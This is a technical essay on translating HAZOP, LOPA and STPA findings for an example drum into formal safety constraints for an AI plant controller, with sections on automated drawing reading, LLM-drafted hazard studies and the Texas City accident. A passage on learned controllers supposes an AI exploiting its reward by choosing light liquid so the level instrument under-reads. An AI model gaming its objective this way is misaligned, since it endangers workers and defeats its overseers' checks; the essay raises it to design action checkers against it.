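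The budget can also respond to the state of the plant, as in *ReSonAte*. If someone disables V-1's trip for maintenance, only the alarm and the operator remain, and the expected rate rises to 0.01 overfills a year. One day in this state uses 27% of the year's budget of 0.0001, and four days exceed it. A controller with access to this calculation could lower the level or reduce the inflow before maintenance begins.

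### The case for screening only

According to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Performed when and by whom*, LOPA's originators expected a single analyst to apply it to perhaps 1 to 10 scenarios for every 100 sections of plant in a HAZOP study, but many companies now overuse it. The consultancy's *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026) argues that a hazard team's qualitative judgement works well for most scenarios, although LOPA can make decisions more consistent.

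A LOPA figure rounded to the nearest power of ten can be wrong by a factor of about three. The product of three such figures can be wrong by a factor of about 30 in either direction from rounding alone. V-1's true rate could therefore be anywhere from one overfill in 300 years to one in 300,000, and a formal proof that it meets the target would be misleadingly precise.

On this view, engineers should use LOPA to decide which hazards need a constraint and how much separate protection each one needs, but leave its final number out of the controller's specification. But dropping the number may also drop the assumptions behind it, and a controller can violate some of them. For V-1, the specification can keep these assumptions as separate requirements: the controller causes at most one demand in ten years, it doesn't answer its own alarm, and technicians test the trip every year. Engineers can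 check each requirement against plant records, even if nobody can confirm that the drum overfills only once in 10,000 years.

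## How much of the translation can software do?

In the V-1 examples so far, a person read each document and wrote each formula. A large plant may have thousands of HAZOP rows, limits and trips, so engineers would like software to do some of this work. Software is good at finding equipment and following connections when the plant's data is in a suitable format. It is less reliable at finding hazards, and it can't determine from the documents alone whether they are right.

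### Which valve does the formula mean?

V-1's trip formula refers to "the inlet valve". Before an action checker can apply the formula at a real plant, someone must specify which of several hundred valves this is and which signal shows that it has closed. Plants identify each item by a tag. Suppose V-1's inlet valve is XV-1, its outlet pump is P-1 and its level instrument is LT-1. The reading M in the formulas is then the output of LT-1. If someone connects M to the instrument on a neighbouring drum, every proof still holds, but the constraint no longer protects V-1.

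Names in real plants are often ambiguous. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a gas turbine controller in which the name RUNG_1 appears in more than 150 places. The assistant, built at the equipment maker GE Vernova, therefore identifies each block of logic by its device, program, task and name together. If a user types a name that fits several blocks, it lists them for the user to choose from.

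Four standards help with identification:

| Standard | What it represents |
|---|---|
| DEXPI | The contents of a P&ID: equipment, pipes, valves, instruments and their connections |
| ISO 15926 | A general data model and vocabulary for process plants, which DEXPI builds on |
| IEC 62424 | The measurement and control functions on a P&ID, and a format for passing them to control-engineering software |
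| CFIHOS | The equipment data and documents that contractors hand over to a plant's owner |

DEXPI comes closest to what a translator needs. Version 2.0, released in October 2025, combined the P&ID standard with a separate one for describing processes, according to *Automated workflow for the configuration of modular plants and HAZOP analysis* (Schmitz, Weber and Kockmann, 2026).

A DEXPI file for V-1 could show that XV-1 feeds the drum and that LT-1 measures its level. It could also store the drum's design pressure and temperature. But none of the four standards has a dedicated place for HAZOP scenarios, the reasons behind operating limits, or the rules for switching between operating modes. An engineer has to take these from other documents and link them to the tags.

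Since a P&ID consists of items and connections, software can convert it into a graph. The nodes are equipment and instruments, and the edges are pipes and signal lines. An open-source library called pyDEXPI does this for DEXPI files. V-1's graph would contain two chains:

XV-1 → V-1 → P-1 (pipes)

V-1 → LT-1 → trip logic → XV-1 (signals)

The proof that V-1 can't overfill assumes that all inflow passes through the inlet valve, XV-1. Software can check this assumption from the drawing by listing every pipe that enters the drum and reporting any that bypasses the valve. The check needs no judgement about hazards, but its result may be wrong if the drawing is out of date.

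### Reading printed drawings

Most industrial P&IDs are still PDFs or paper drawings, as Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026) note in *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams*. Someone has to convert these before software can use them.

Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, tried this with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Their first drawing, of a plant that separates nitrogen, had 38 tagged items and 53 connections. When the model read everything in one step, it found 86% of the tags and 56% of the connections. In the best method, one copy of the model first listed the tags, then a second worked out the connections from that list, a short process description and a document of common design rules. This method found all the tags and 81% of the connections.

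The second copy did not have the drawing, so it inferred the connections from what is normal for such a plant. This is risky for a safety specification because the unusual connections matter most. If V-1 had an unusual second inlet pipe with no tag of its own, this method would probably leave it out.

GE Vernova got worse results with printed control logic. Fu and Gabriel gave each page of a 6,979-page PDF to a model that reads images. The results from single pages looked plausible, but over the whole document only 51% of the connections it extracted were real, and only 36% of the equations were exactly right. The model extracted items even from the 65% of pages that weren't diagrams. It also lost connections that ran from one page to the next, dropped terms from equations and left out the word "not".

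A missing "not" can reverse the meaning of shutdown logic. V-1's latch contains the term T ∧ ¬R, which keeps the trip active until someone presses reset. Without the ¬, once the level fell, the trip would stay active only while someone was pressing the button.

The team abandoned this approach after they asked the controls engineers and learned that the software used to write the logic could export it as a table. Another program loaded the 168,220 rows for one controller in under ten seconds, without guessing at connections. GE Vernova now uses this method at two gas power plants, where engineers use it to trace the possible causes of a trip. The system can't send commands to the plant. A language model interprets some of the questions and explains the answers, but ordinary code searches the graph. Fu and Gabriel recommend looking for the original data before choosing an AI model, and say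 the same applies to P&IDs.

Language models also answer questions about a plant better when they have good data. Alimin and Schweidtmann built ChatP&ID, which answers questions about a DEXPI drawing, such as which valves to close to isolate a tank. They tested it in September 2025 with 19 questions about a simple one-page P&ID. GPT-5 scored 0.94 out of 1 with a simplified graph and 0.76 with an image. The cheaper GPT-5-mini scored 0.91 with the graph.

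This last score, which the paper's abstract calls 91% accuracy, is an average of marks for relatedness, completeness, correctness and coherence, not the share of answers that were correct. GPT-5-mini marked every answer, including its own. When one model misread the pressure at which a relief valve opens, its answer received 0.2 for correctness but 0.6 for relatedness, even though a wrong pressure can't be used in a safety specification.

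### Following a deviation along the graph

Software can use a graph and some rules to reproduce part of a HAZOP team's reasoning. If P-1 stops, a rule for pumps turns this into "no flow" in the pipes on both sides. The software follows the inlet pipe back to V-1, where a rule for drums turns "no flow out" into "more level" if liquid is still entering. Another rule gives the consequence, an overfilled drum. The software then searches for safeguards connected to V-1 and finds the alarm and the trip. This produces most of the HAZOP row that a translator would otherwise start from.

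*preHAZOP* (Oeing, Holtermann and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler tool that looks for known patterns. The tool's database is a spreadsheet in which each row describes a hazard and the sequence of equipment that makes it possible. In one row, a pump follows a vessel that has an inert gas supply. If the gas supply fails while the pump is emptying the vessel, the pressure falls and the vessel may buckle. The software searches the graph for this sequence. It also records existing safeguards, but it doesn't count a relief valve as a safeguard if another valve could cut it off from the vessel.

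To rank the risks, preHAZOP adds temperatures, pressures and substances from a process simulation. For example, it sets the size of a leak from a continuous process at 20 minutes of flow. It then combines the leak's severity, or the cost of the damaged equipment, with a preset likelihood.

The test case was a plant that distils ethanol and water, with 242 components. preHAZOP found 21 scenarios of ten types, and Oeing and colleagues could confirm from the drawing that each arrangement of equipment existed. Three of the scenarios, in which a cooling failure makes a vessel leak, were not real hazards, because the liquid would reach at most about 100 °C and the vessels could withstand 150 °C. The tool had marked these scenarios for a manual temperature check, so an engineer could dismiss them.

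Nobody compared the results with a human HAZOP study, so the number of missed hazards is unknown. But none of the 21 scenarios concerns a high level. The list includes the mechanical failure of a pump that empties two vessels, but gives pump damage as the only consequence. In V-1, the same failure overfills the drum.

Schmitz and colleagues extended preHAZOP to modular plants, which companies assemble from standard units and rearrange for new products. Each new arrangement needs a new safety study. Their software joins the units' P&IDs into one graph and follows deviations along it. Separate rules cover how a deviation starts in each type of equipment, what damage it does there, how it travels along different pipes, and how the next piece of equipment responds. By default, it follows a deviation through at most six nodes to keep the list of results manageable, so it can miss a cause further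 away.

The software was tested on a laboratory reactor with two dosing units and a heating unit. In one case, hydrogen peroxide reacted with sodium thiosulfate and heated the reactor from 40 to 110 °C. The software reported that 110 °C exceeded the temperature limits of the reactor and a downstream pump, and that hydrogen peroxide should not touch stainless steel. A person had estimated the temperature rise and entered it by hand. The software compared that figure with the limits in the P&ID but didn't work out how much heat the reaction would produce.

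The extension covers "no", "more" and "less" for temperature, flow and pressure. Like the original, it omits level, so neither version would produce V-1's row for "more level". Adding the rule would be easy once someone noticed the gap. But adding many rules has a drawback, since Oeing and colleagues report that an earlier tool generated too many irrelevant scenarios.

Industry is interested in automating HAZOP partly because manual studies are slow. Go Digital Energy's *Open Digital Ecosystem* (2026) puts the effort at two to six weeks per study and proposes automated HAZOP as a test of whether DEXPI 2.0 lets different companies' software work together. Most AI tools for HAZOP are still concepts, prototypes or limited pilots, according to the review *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026).

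### Language models in place of the team

A language model doesn't need a rule for every hazard, because its training data describes many accidents and plants. It can suggest scenarios that a rule database lacks, but it can also produce ones that make no sense.

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested four leading models. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they generated were semantically valid, according to Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026). Another study in Siddique's survey found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 proposed for STPA, the method that starts from a controller's commands.

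Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do much better. The percentages also measure only the share of suggestions that were acceptable. A model that made ten valid suggestions but missed a catastrophic hazard would score 100%. Measuring how many hazards a model missed would require a complete list of the plant's hazards, which nobody has.

### What reviewers stop looking for

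Siddique argues that having software draft the hazard study and engineers correct it can produce a worse study than engineers would have written alone. Reviewers tend to think in the draft's categories and spend most of their time checking its contents instead of looking for omissions. If they find something new, they may doubt it because the AI didn't mention it. Managers may also cut the time for the study because the draft took only minutes.

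Siddique puts these effects into a simple model. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the draft didn't affect the engineer, the two together would find about 95%. But suppose that the draft narrows the engineer's view to 80% of the possible failures, that only 30% of the effort goes into searching, that 70% of new findings survive self-doubt, and that the engineer has 60% of the usual time. These multiply to

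0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

The engineer then finds only about 9% of the hazards that the AI missed, and the total is 68%. By Siddique's formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of the hazards by itself before this arrangement matched the engineer alone. (The paper gives 74%, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

If the engineer works first and the AI then looks for gaps, the model gives a total of 90%. The comparison favors this order because it assumes the engineer has the full time. If the engineer's ability falls to 60% of normal here too, the total is about 67%, no better than reviewing a draft. The benefit of working first therefore depends on managers not cutting the engineer's time.

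All these inputs are assumptions, and Siddique says that nobody has measured them in safety work. Siddique does cite some evidence from outside safety work, a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help made performance 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond the AI's ability. In preHAZOP's distillation test, for example, a team that spent its session confirming 21 scenarios might never ask what happens when a vessel fills up. The team could instead go through the guide words first and open the software's list afterwards, which would take little effort.

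### From text to formula

Once a hazard is on the list, software can draft the constraint. Language models can write temporal logic, but they can misread ordinary words such as "unless". Automatic checks can catch some of these errors:

| Error in V-1's specification | How to find it |
|---|---|
| The formula names a valve that doesn't exist | Compare its tags with the P&ID data |
| The trip point is 40 m instead of 4.0 m | Look for conditions that can never occur |
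| One formula closes the inlet while another requires it to be open | Search for contradictions |
| Two documents give different closing times for the valve | Compare the documents, then test the valve |
| Every document gives the same wrong level limit | Ask an engineer who knows the drum |
| The drawing omits a second inlet pipe | Look at the plant |

Another check is to have two models translate the same sentence separately, then use software to search for a situation in which their formulas disagree. If one model writes M ≥ 4.0 and the other writes M > 4.0, the software can show the disagreement to a process engineer, who can decide whether the trip should activate at exactly 4.0 m without having to read any logic. This check may miss an error in the original sentence, because both models may translate the error accurately.

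Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026) propose a similar division of work in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*. Companies would keep a plant's design as machine-readable files with a full history of changes, as programmers do with software. AI agents would propose changes, automated tests would check them, and engineers would approve them. The tests would cover file formats first, then agreement between documents, physical limits such as mass and energy balances, and safety requirements such as separation distances.

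They argue that verification is now the limiting step, because agents can propose designs faster than anyone can check them. A second AI agent could review the work, but its review wouldn't be truly independent if it used the same model as the first. The article is an opinion piece, and Demeyer founded a company that sells software for this kind of work. For old plants, the first obstacle may be a lack of usable data, as the article also acknowledges.

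The claim is still plausible for safety constraints. The expert in the robot-dressing project needed about four minutes per requirement. At that rate, 5,000 formulas for a plant would take more than 300 hours of an expert's time, however quickly software drafted them. Engineers could save time by reviewing a library of shared rules once and reusing it at many plants. But if the library has no entry for "more level", every plant that relies on it will lack the corresponding constraint.

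## What do hazard studies miss?

A translator can turn every row of a HAZOP study into a correct formula and still omit a hazard that the study team never recorded. If the team studying V-1 had overlooked the stopped pump, the world model might always allow liquid to leave the drum. A verifier could then prove that the drum never overfills, and the proof would not reveal the missing hazard.

### How complete are HAZOP studies?

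Nobody has a full list of a plant's hazards, so researchers compare a hazard study with later accidents or with a second team's findings.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and took 18 more from a databank. They judged that an analyst applying four methods, including HAZOP, to the whole plant would have found 55% of the contributing factors. The analyst would have found 66% of the factors involving physical equipment, 49% of those involving human actions, and 33% of those involving management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misjudgements of the state of the process were the hardest to find.

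Suokas and Pyy made these judgements knowing what had gone wrong, which can make a hazard look easier to spot than it was. On the other hand, incidents come from hazards that somebody failed to prevent, and those may be harder to find than most. The 55% also covers all four methods, and HAZOP alone may do better or worse. Still, the figure isn't unusual. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) write in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* that studies of this kind commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

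The consultancy Process Improvement Institute reports much better results from experiments at several sites, where two equally expert teams studied the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy leads HAZOP studies commercially and gives no data to support these figures.

If the two teams' omissions were independent, both would miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the major scenarios. But the teams use the same drawings and guide words, and they learned from the same industry. If V-1's drawing omits a second inlet pipe, both teams will probably miss it, and comparing their worksheets won't reveal it. An accident can reveal what everyone missed, which may be one reason the accident studies give lower figures.

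Lauridsen and colleagues report that the seven teams that analysed the same ammonia storage site all identified the most important events, but selected scenarios that differed substantially in detail. This result is more reassuring for a risk ranking than for a formal specification, which needs the details. For example, two teams may agree that a tank can overflow while only one of them records the closed valve that causes it.

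*The sprint project*, a report from the Technical University of Denmark, lists 17 sources of error and omission in HAZOP and matches 12 of them to accidents that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated. Before a release of oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid, the P&ID had left out an emergency power supply. At BP's Texas City refinery, the study relied on high-level alarms that didn't work. At Sterigenics, the team evaluated no explosion scenarios. These cases don't establish how often each error occurs. A translator might catch a broken alarm by checking maintenance records, but would have nothing to check for an explosion that nobody considered.

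Combining automated HAZOP with manual work seems to help. *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) draws on more than 30 years of experience, including several full-scale validation studies, and reports that the combination significantly improved the quality of the studies and saved a limited amount of effort. But *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) considers attempts at partial automation not fully satisfactory and calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment.

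Some hazards are missing from the worksheet because the team discussed them but didn't record them. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* and found that a small minority recorded only items that required action. If V-1's team had worked this way and been satisfied with the alarm and trip, it would have written nothing about "more level". A translator can look for such gaps by comparing the worksheet with the cause-and-effect matrix. A trip that matches no row suggests that the team either discussed a hazard without recording it or never discussed it.

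### One section and one failure at a time

Pasman and Rogers cite a critique by Paul Baybutt, who found many kinds of weakness in HAZOP studies. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018) attributes missed scenarios to the limits of the method, the behaviour of the team, and poor quality control. Better people and more time can help with the last two, but the method would still have limits.

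A HAZOP team normally examines one deviation in one section of the plant at a time, and assumes that everything else works as designed. Checking every pair of deviations would be impractical. A study with 1,000 deviations has 499,500 possible pairs. At five minutes per pair, a team that met four hours a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 40 years. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* calls this problem combinatorial explosion.

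Two faults that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose V-1's pump has stopped with the inlet fully open, and the team asks what happens if the trip works less well than it should. The team considers an inlet valve that takes three minutes to close instead of one, and a level instrument that reads 0.3 m low instead of 0.1 m.

| Condition of the trip | True level when the trip activates | Highest level after the trip |
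|---|---|---|
| Both parts within their normal limits | 4.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Slow valve | 4.1 m | 4.4 m |
| Low reading | 4.3 m | 4.4 m |
| Slow valve and low reading | 4.3 m | 4.6 m |

Either fault alone leaves the drum below its safe operating limit of 4.5 m, so the team could reasonably accept both. Together they take it over the limit. The condition for safety is a joint one:

e + 0.1c ≤ 0.5

where e is how many metres too low the instrument reads and c is the closing time in minutes.

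A verifier can check every combination of e and c in a given range, which a team in a meeting can't, so a formal model can improve on the study it came from. But the translator has to let both quantities vary. If the translator copies into the world model the assumption that readings are never more than 0.1 m wrong, the verifier will only confirm what the team already believed.

Safeguards in different sections can also work against each other. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands. While operators were warming up the reactors, an unexpected reaction produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level, and a protection system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid from reaching the flare. Every protective device had worked as designed up to that point,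 but closing the outlet trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices.

In a formal specification, one formula might require the outlet to close at a high level and another might require it to stay open at a high pressure. Software could report this conflict only if the world model allows a high level and a high pressure at the same time. At Moerdijk, everyone believed that the liquid used for heating couldn't react with the catalyst in the reactors. A model built on that belief might have excluded the pressure rise, so the software wouldn't have reported the conflict.

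### What a learned controller adds

Most existing HAZOP studies assume ordinary control loops. In V-1, such a loop reads the level, adjusts one valve and fails in a few familiar ways, such as a stuck valve or a signal that drops to zero. Leveson argues that software seldom fails like this and usually causes accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. Operators also increasingly supervise automation instead of running the process directly, which requires harder problem-solving and more training. Leveson expects AI in process control to add to these difficulties for operators, but the article includes no test of that prediction on an AI controller.

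Suppose an AI runs ten drums like V-1 that all drain into one pipe. Under ordinary control, their levels might be anywhere between 1.0 and 2.5 m. If the pipe blocks while every inlet is fully open, the alarms sound at different times, between 5 and 20 minutes later. An AI rewarded for storing liquid might hold all ten drums at 2.5 m. The same blockage would then set off all ten alarms after five minutes, and one operator would have ten minutes to deal with all of them. The HAZOP row for each drum lists the alarm as a safeguard, which made sense when the team wrote it because they had no reason to expect ten identical levels.

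A controller may also learn to exploit an error in its objective. Suppose V-1's instrument infers the level from the weight of the liquid. If the liquid is 10% lighter than the calibration assumes, a reading of 4.0 m means a true level of more than 4.4 m. The usual 0.1 m error and the minute that the valve takes to close then bring the level above 4.6 m. A HAZOP team might treat light liquid as a rare accident. But if the AI can choose the blend, is rewarded for the volume it stores and is penalized only when the reading passes 2.5 m, it can increase its reward by choosing light liquid every day, because the drum then holds more before the reading reaches 2.5 m.

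Unfamiliar inputs are even harder to cover in a HAZOP worksheet row. If the level reading sticks at 2.0 m and the target is 2.2 m, an engineer knows that an ordinary loop will open the inlet further. A neural network trained on normal operation may have had no training examples in which a reading stayed constant while the flows changed. Engineers cannot predict its response from first principles, and testing it with one stuck value may reveal little about how it would respond to another.

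The team doesn't need to predict every bad command if an action checker rejects any that could take the drum past its limit. The checker works the same way whether the cause was a bad objective, a strange input or a programming error. But it relies on a world model that assumes the level reading is accurate to within 0.1 m, and the light liquid makes that assumption false. Engineers would have to measure the density separately or restrict the controller to blends for which the assumption holds.

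### Studying the controller itself

Safety engineers began adapting HAZOP to computers in the early 1990s. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, mention CHAZOP for computer-based systems and PES-HAZOP for programmable electronics. They argue that these methods don't suit machine learning and propose a method called HILLS, which divides the study into three levels.

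The system level largely follows an ordinary HAZOP and covers data flows as well as hardware. In the example, an underwater robot uses a camera to find its dock. Loss of camera data is one cause of the deviation "no action", which leads to an erratic path. An acoustic guidance system is one remedy.

The next level examines how developers made the model, including how they collected and labelled its data. Here, the guide word "less" means too little data instead of too little water, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues call problems at this level latent hazards because they can't cause an accident directly. For example, wrongly labelled images can make the robot's vision less accurate. The team also looks for attacks, such as an intruder tampering with the training data. The innermost level covers the working parts of the model, such as the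 layers that extract features from an image.

For V-1, "less data" might prompt someone to ask how many stopped pumps appear in the training records, and "part of the objective" might lead them to notice that the reward ignores density. A conventional HAZOP doesn't cover either issue. The answers are also hard to express in temporal logic, since "the training data contains enough pump failures" isn't a statement about levels and valves. An engineer could record it alongside the formulas as a condition for approving the controller. The robot example shows how HILLS works but gives little idea of how many hazards the method would find at a chemical plant.

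STPA, introduced earlier as a source of formulas, also starts with the controller. The analyst lists the dangerous commands, then asks what could lead to each one. The controller's model of the process may be wrong, or its feedback may be late or missing. For example, V-1's controller might leave the inlet open because its model wrongly shows the pump running and it receives no pump status signal. The analysis therefore leads to a requirement for that signal.

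A learned controller makes this step harder because nobody can read its model of the process from its code. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including a controller that learns to adjust insulin doses. They found that the main steps still apply but need adapting to opaque models. In the insulin case, the lead author met two machine-learning researchers monthly for eight months to gather the information.

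### Does STPA find more than HAZOP?

Leveson considers most published comparisons of HAZOP and STPA poor, because they often use simple systems and have experts do the HAZOP but beginners do the STPA. The best one, in Leveson's view, is a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a carbon dioxide removal unit at a fertiliser plant. A qualified HAZOP team had examined the unit before it started up, and independent reviewers had checked the results. The HAZOP produced 436 actions but missed the need to shut a seal gas valve whenever another part of the plant, the methanator, tripped. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

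A separate team then applied STPA using only the design information available before the plant started, without knowing about the fire. The team identified the fire's causes and the corrective actions. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, took less than half the time, and was less familiar with the unit.

The missing requirement is exactly the kind that a controller's specification needs:

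G (methanator trips → F≤t (seal gas valve closed))

where t is the time allowed. If a translator had formalised all 436 actions perfectly, this formula would still have been absent.

The comparison favors STPA, though, because HAZOP had already failed in this case, so STPA could only match it or do better on the hazard that mattered most. A fair test would also include plants where HAZOP had found the cause of a later accident, to see whether STPA found it too. The account comes from Leveson, who developed STPA. It is good evidence that an expert HAZOP can miss a fault in control logic, but we can't tell from one unit how often this happens.

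Process Improvement Institute attributes most missed scenarios to companies that don't let the team study startup, shutdown and maintenance, and says that a well-run HAZOP finds nearly all the major ones. The fertiliser case counts against this, because the HAZOP team was experienced and its work was reviewed. Both claims may be right for different hazards, if HAZOP is good at finding what happens when equipment fails but weaker when every component works as designed.

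People usually object to STPA because of the work involved and the lack of numbers. The fertiliser team worked quickly, and Leveson cites lower costs in other industries, but she also says that cost comparisons with HAZOP are still needed. Analysing a controller that runs fifty valves could take much longer than analysing a single unit.

The lack of numbers is deliberate. In the theory behind STPA, risk depends on how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not on the probability of failure. This suits a missing line of logic, which has no yearly failure rate. At the fertiliser plant, the seal gas valve would have stayed open at every methanator trip until someone corrected the design. But a company still has to decide whether V-1's trip may fail once in 100 demands or once in 1,000. STPA doesn't cover that decision, so the company would need LOPA. It therefore makes sense to use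 STPA for the controller's logic and keep HAZOP and LOPA for equipment failures.

Even a plant that uses all three will miss some scenarios. Pasman and Rogers recommend learning from near misses and upsets to find them. If V-1's alarm sounds and no cause in the worksheet explains it, the engineers have probably found a missing row. They should add the scenario to both the HAZOP study and the controller's world model.

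## Which limits hold during startup and shutdown?

V-1's normal level range is 1.0 to 2.5 m, so a controller required to keep the level in that range at all times violates the requirement as soon as startup begins with an empty drum. Even at full inflow, the level takes ten minutes to reach 1.0 m.

Some trips would also stop the plant from starting. Suppose the owner adds a trip that stops V-1's outlet pump when too little liquid flows through it. The flow is zero until the pump runs, so the trip would stop the pump as soon as it started. The program therefore has to ignore the trip briefly:

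G (low flow ∧ pump has run for over 30 seconds → stop pump)

This bypass ends by itself, unlike one that someone has to remember to remove.

*Startup Hazards*, a 2005 bulletin from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), lists other ways a plant that is starting up differs from one already running. Feed tanks may be empty, manual valves may be in the wrong position, and operators have had little practice. Operators also run many automatic systems by hand during startup, according to a CSB (2005) safety bulletin.

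### How much more dangerous is startup?

People often say that half of all process safety incidents happen during transient operations, such as startup and shutdown, which take up less than a tenth of operating time. If that share were exactly a tenth, incidents would be nine times as frequent per hour as in normal running. The figure appears in *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 *Chemical Processing* article by the ExxonMobil engineers Ostrowski and Keim, who cite articles from 1998. But their definition of transient operations also covers emergencies, including runaway reactions and leaks. If the original count used this definition, it classed some incidents as transient only because something had already gone wrong.

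A CSB safety digest repeats the 50% figure and attributes it to a 2010 study of refining. It also says that incidents are five times more frequent during startup than in normal operation. The fivefold figure comes from a 1995 CCPS book, which cites a 1992 list of large property losses, so it probably describes expensive accidents better than small leaks or injuries. The oil company Amoco found a tenfold difference in 15 years of its own data.

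Other sources give only the share of incidents that occur in these phases. *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (2013) reports that about 65% of incidents occur during startup and shutdown. In the CSB's 2005 bulletin, only three of the 38 significant incidents the agency had investigated since 1998 occurred during startup of continuous equipment, but those three killed 22 people. This count excludes shutdowns and batch processes, and the CSB investigates only selected accidents.

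The evidence consistently suggests that startup is several times as dangerous per hour as normal running, but none of these figures is reliable enough to use in a risk calculation for V-1.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, BP was restarting part of its Texas City refinery after maintenance, including the raffinate splitter, a distillation tower 52 m tall. The tower's level instrument covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom and could not measure levels above about 2.7 m. The startup procedure called for a reading of 50%, with the outlet valve under automatic control.

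The night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m., according to CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). An alarm sounded when the level reading reached 72%. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at about 78% but was broken. The operator kept filling until the reading was 99%, when the true level was about 4 m, and then the crew stopped the startup. The procedure covered only one continuous startup. The night shift recorded what it had done in a single line in the logbook.

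The day shift resumed the startup at 9:51 a.m. and fed the tower at about 20,000 barrels a day. The operator had closed the outlet valve after a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, so almost nothing left the tower for three hours.

| Time | Instrument reading | Level implied by the reading | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
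| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The instrument measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a weight. Once liquid covered the weight, adding more didn't change the reading, but heating made the liquid less dense, so the reading fell. The instrument's data sheet was out of date, and technicians had probably calibrated it for the wrong density. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the falling reading looked normal.

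When the pressure rose at 12:41 p.m., the crew thought the bottom of the tower was too hot. They vented some gas, reduced the heat and began opening the outlet valve. The hot liquid that flowed out passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. By 1:04 p.m. more liquid was leaving than entering, but the liquid in the tower was expanding and the level kept rising. Ten minutes later liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that led down to the relief valves. The valves opened and sent it to a drum with a stack open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and the vapour exploded at 1:20 p.m. The explosion killed 15 workers, all in or near trailers close to the drum, and injured 180 people.

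In 15 of the unit's last 19 startups, including this one, the level in the tower rose above the instrument's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The operators were trying to avoid a low level, which could cut the flow to a furnace and damage its tubes. They didn't know how dangerous a high level was, and they would not have learned it from BP's documents. The tower's operating limits included no maximum level, and three HAZOP studies had not identified that an overfill could send liquid through the relief valves. There was no automatic trip to stop the feed.

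### Which constraint would have caught it?

A translator would have found no safe operating limit for a high level, but could have used the 72% alarm:

G (reading ≥ 72% → feed off)

A controller that obeyed this rule would have stopped the feed at 3:09 a.m., ten hours before the explosion, and kept it off, because even the faulty reading never fell below 72% before the tower overflowed. This was partly luck, since another hour of heating might have brought the reading below 72% while the tower was full. The rule would also have interrupted most of the earlier startups, so BP might have relaxed it.

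A better constraint would use the flows:

liquid in the tower = liquid at the start + total inflow − total outflow

The control system displayed the two flows on different screens and didn't calculate the balance between them. The outflow meter was wrong too, showing about 4,100 barrels a day when the valve was shut. A formula that required only some outflow would have been satisfied with the valve closed. Even with this error, the balance would have shown 80% of the feed staying in the tower. By 11:16 a.m. it would have implied a level of very roughly 17 m, when the level instrument showed 2.6 m.

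The controller could also compare the level reading with the balance and stop the feed if they disagree. With V-1's outlet shut and its inlet fully open, the level rises 0.5 m in five minutes. Each reading may be wrong by 0.1 m, so a second reading taken five minutes after the first should be at least 0.3 m higher. If it isn't, an instrument is faulty or liquid is leaving by an unknown route. At Texas City the check would have had to allow for liquid filling pipes and heat exchangers, but it would have shown a disagreement long before the pressure rose.

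### Giving V-1 modes

Most of V-1's limits could depend on its mode:

| Mode | Inlet valve | Outlet pump | Level | Mode ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Closed | Off | Reading of 0.1 m or less | An operator authorises filling |
| Filling | At most 30 m³/h | Off | Reading reaches 1.1 m within 25 minutes | Reading reaches 1.1 m |
| Running | Set by the controller | On | 1.0 to 2.5 m | An operator orders a shutdown |
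| Draining | Closed | On until the low-low trip stops it; an operator drains the rest | Never rises | Reading is 0.1 m or less |

Running begins when the pump starts. The threshold for leaving the filling mode is an instrument reading of 1.1 m, because the true level is then at least 1.0 m. At worst, the instrument shows 1.1 m only when the true level reaches 1.2 m, which takes 24 minutes at half flow.

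Each row becomes a set of formulas, such as

G (filling → inflow ≤ 30 m³/h ∧ pump off)

G (running → L ≥ 1.0)

The safe operating limit, G (L ≤ 4.5), and the high-level trip apply in every mode, so they need no condition.

This table has a gap. If the reading reaches 1.1 m and the pump fails to start, the filling mode has ended but the running mode hasn't begun. Both formulas are then true because their "if" parts are false, while liquid continues to enter the drum. The level reaches the trip about an hour later. The filling mode should last until the pump is confirmed to be running, and the controller should shut the inlet if confirmation takes more than a minute or two.

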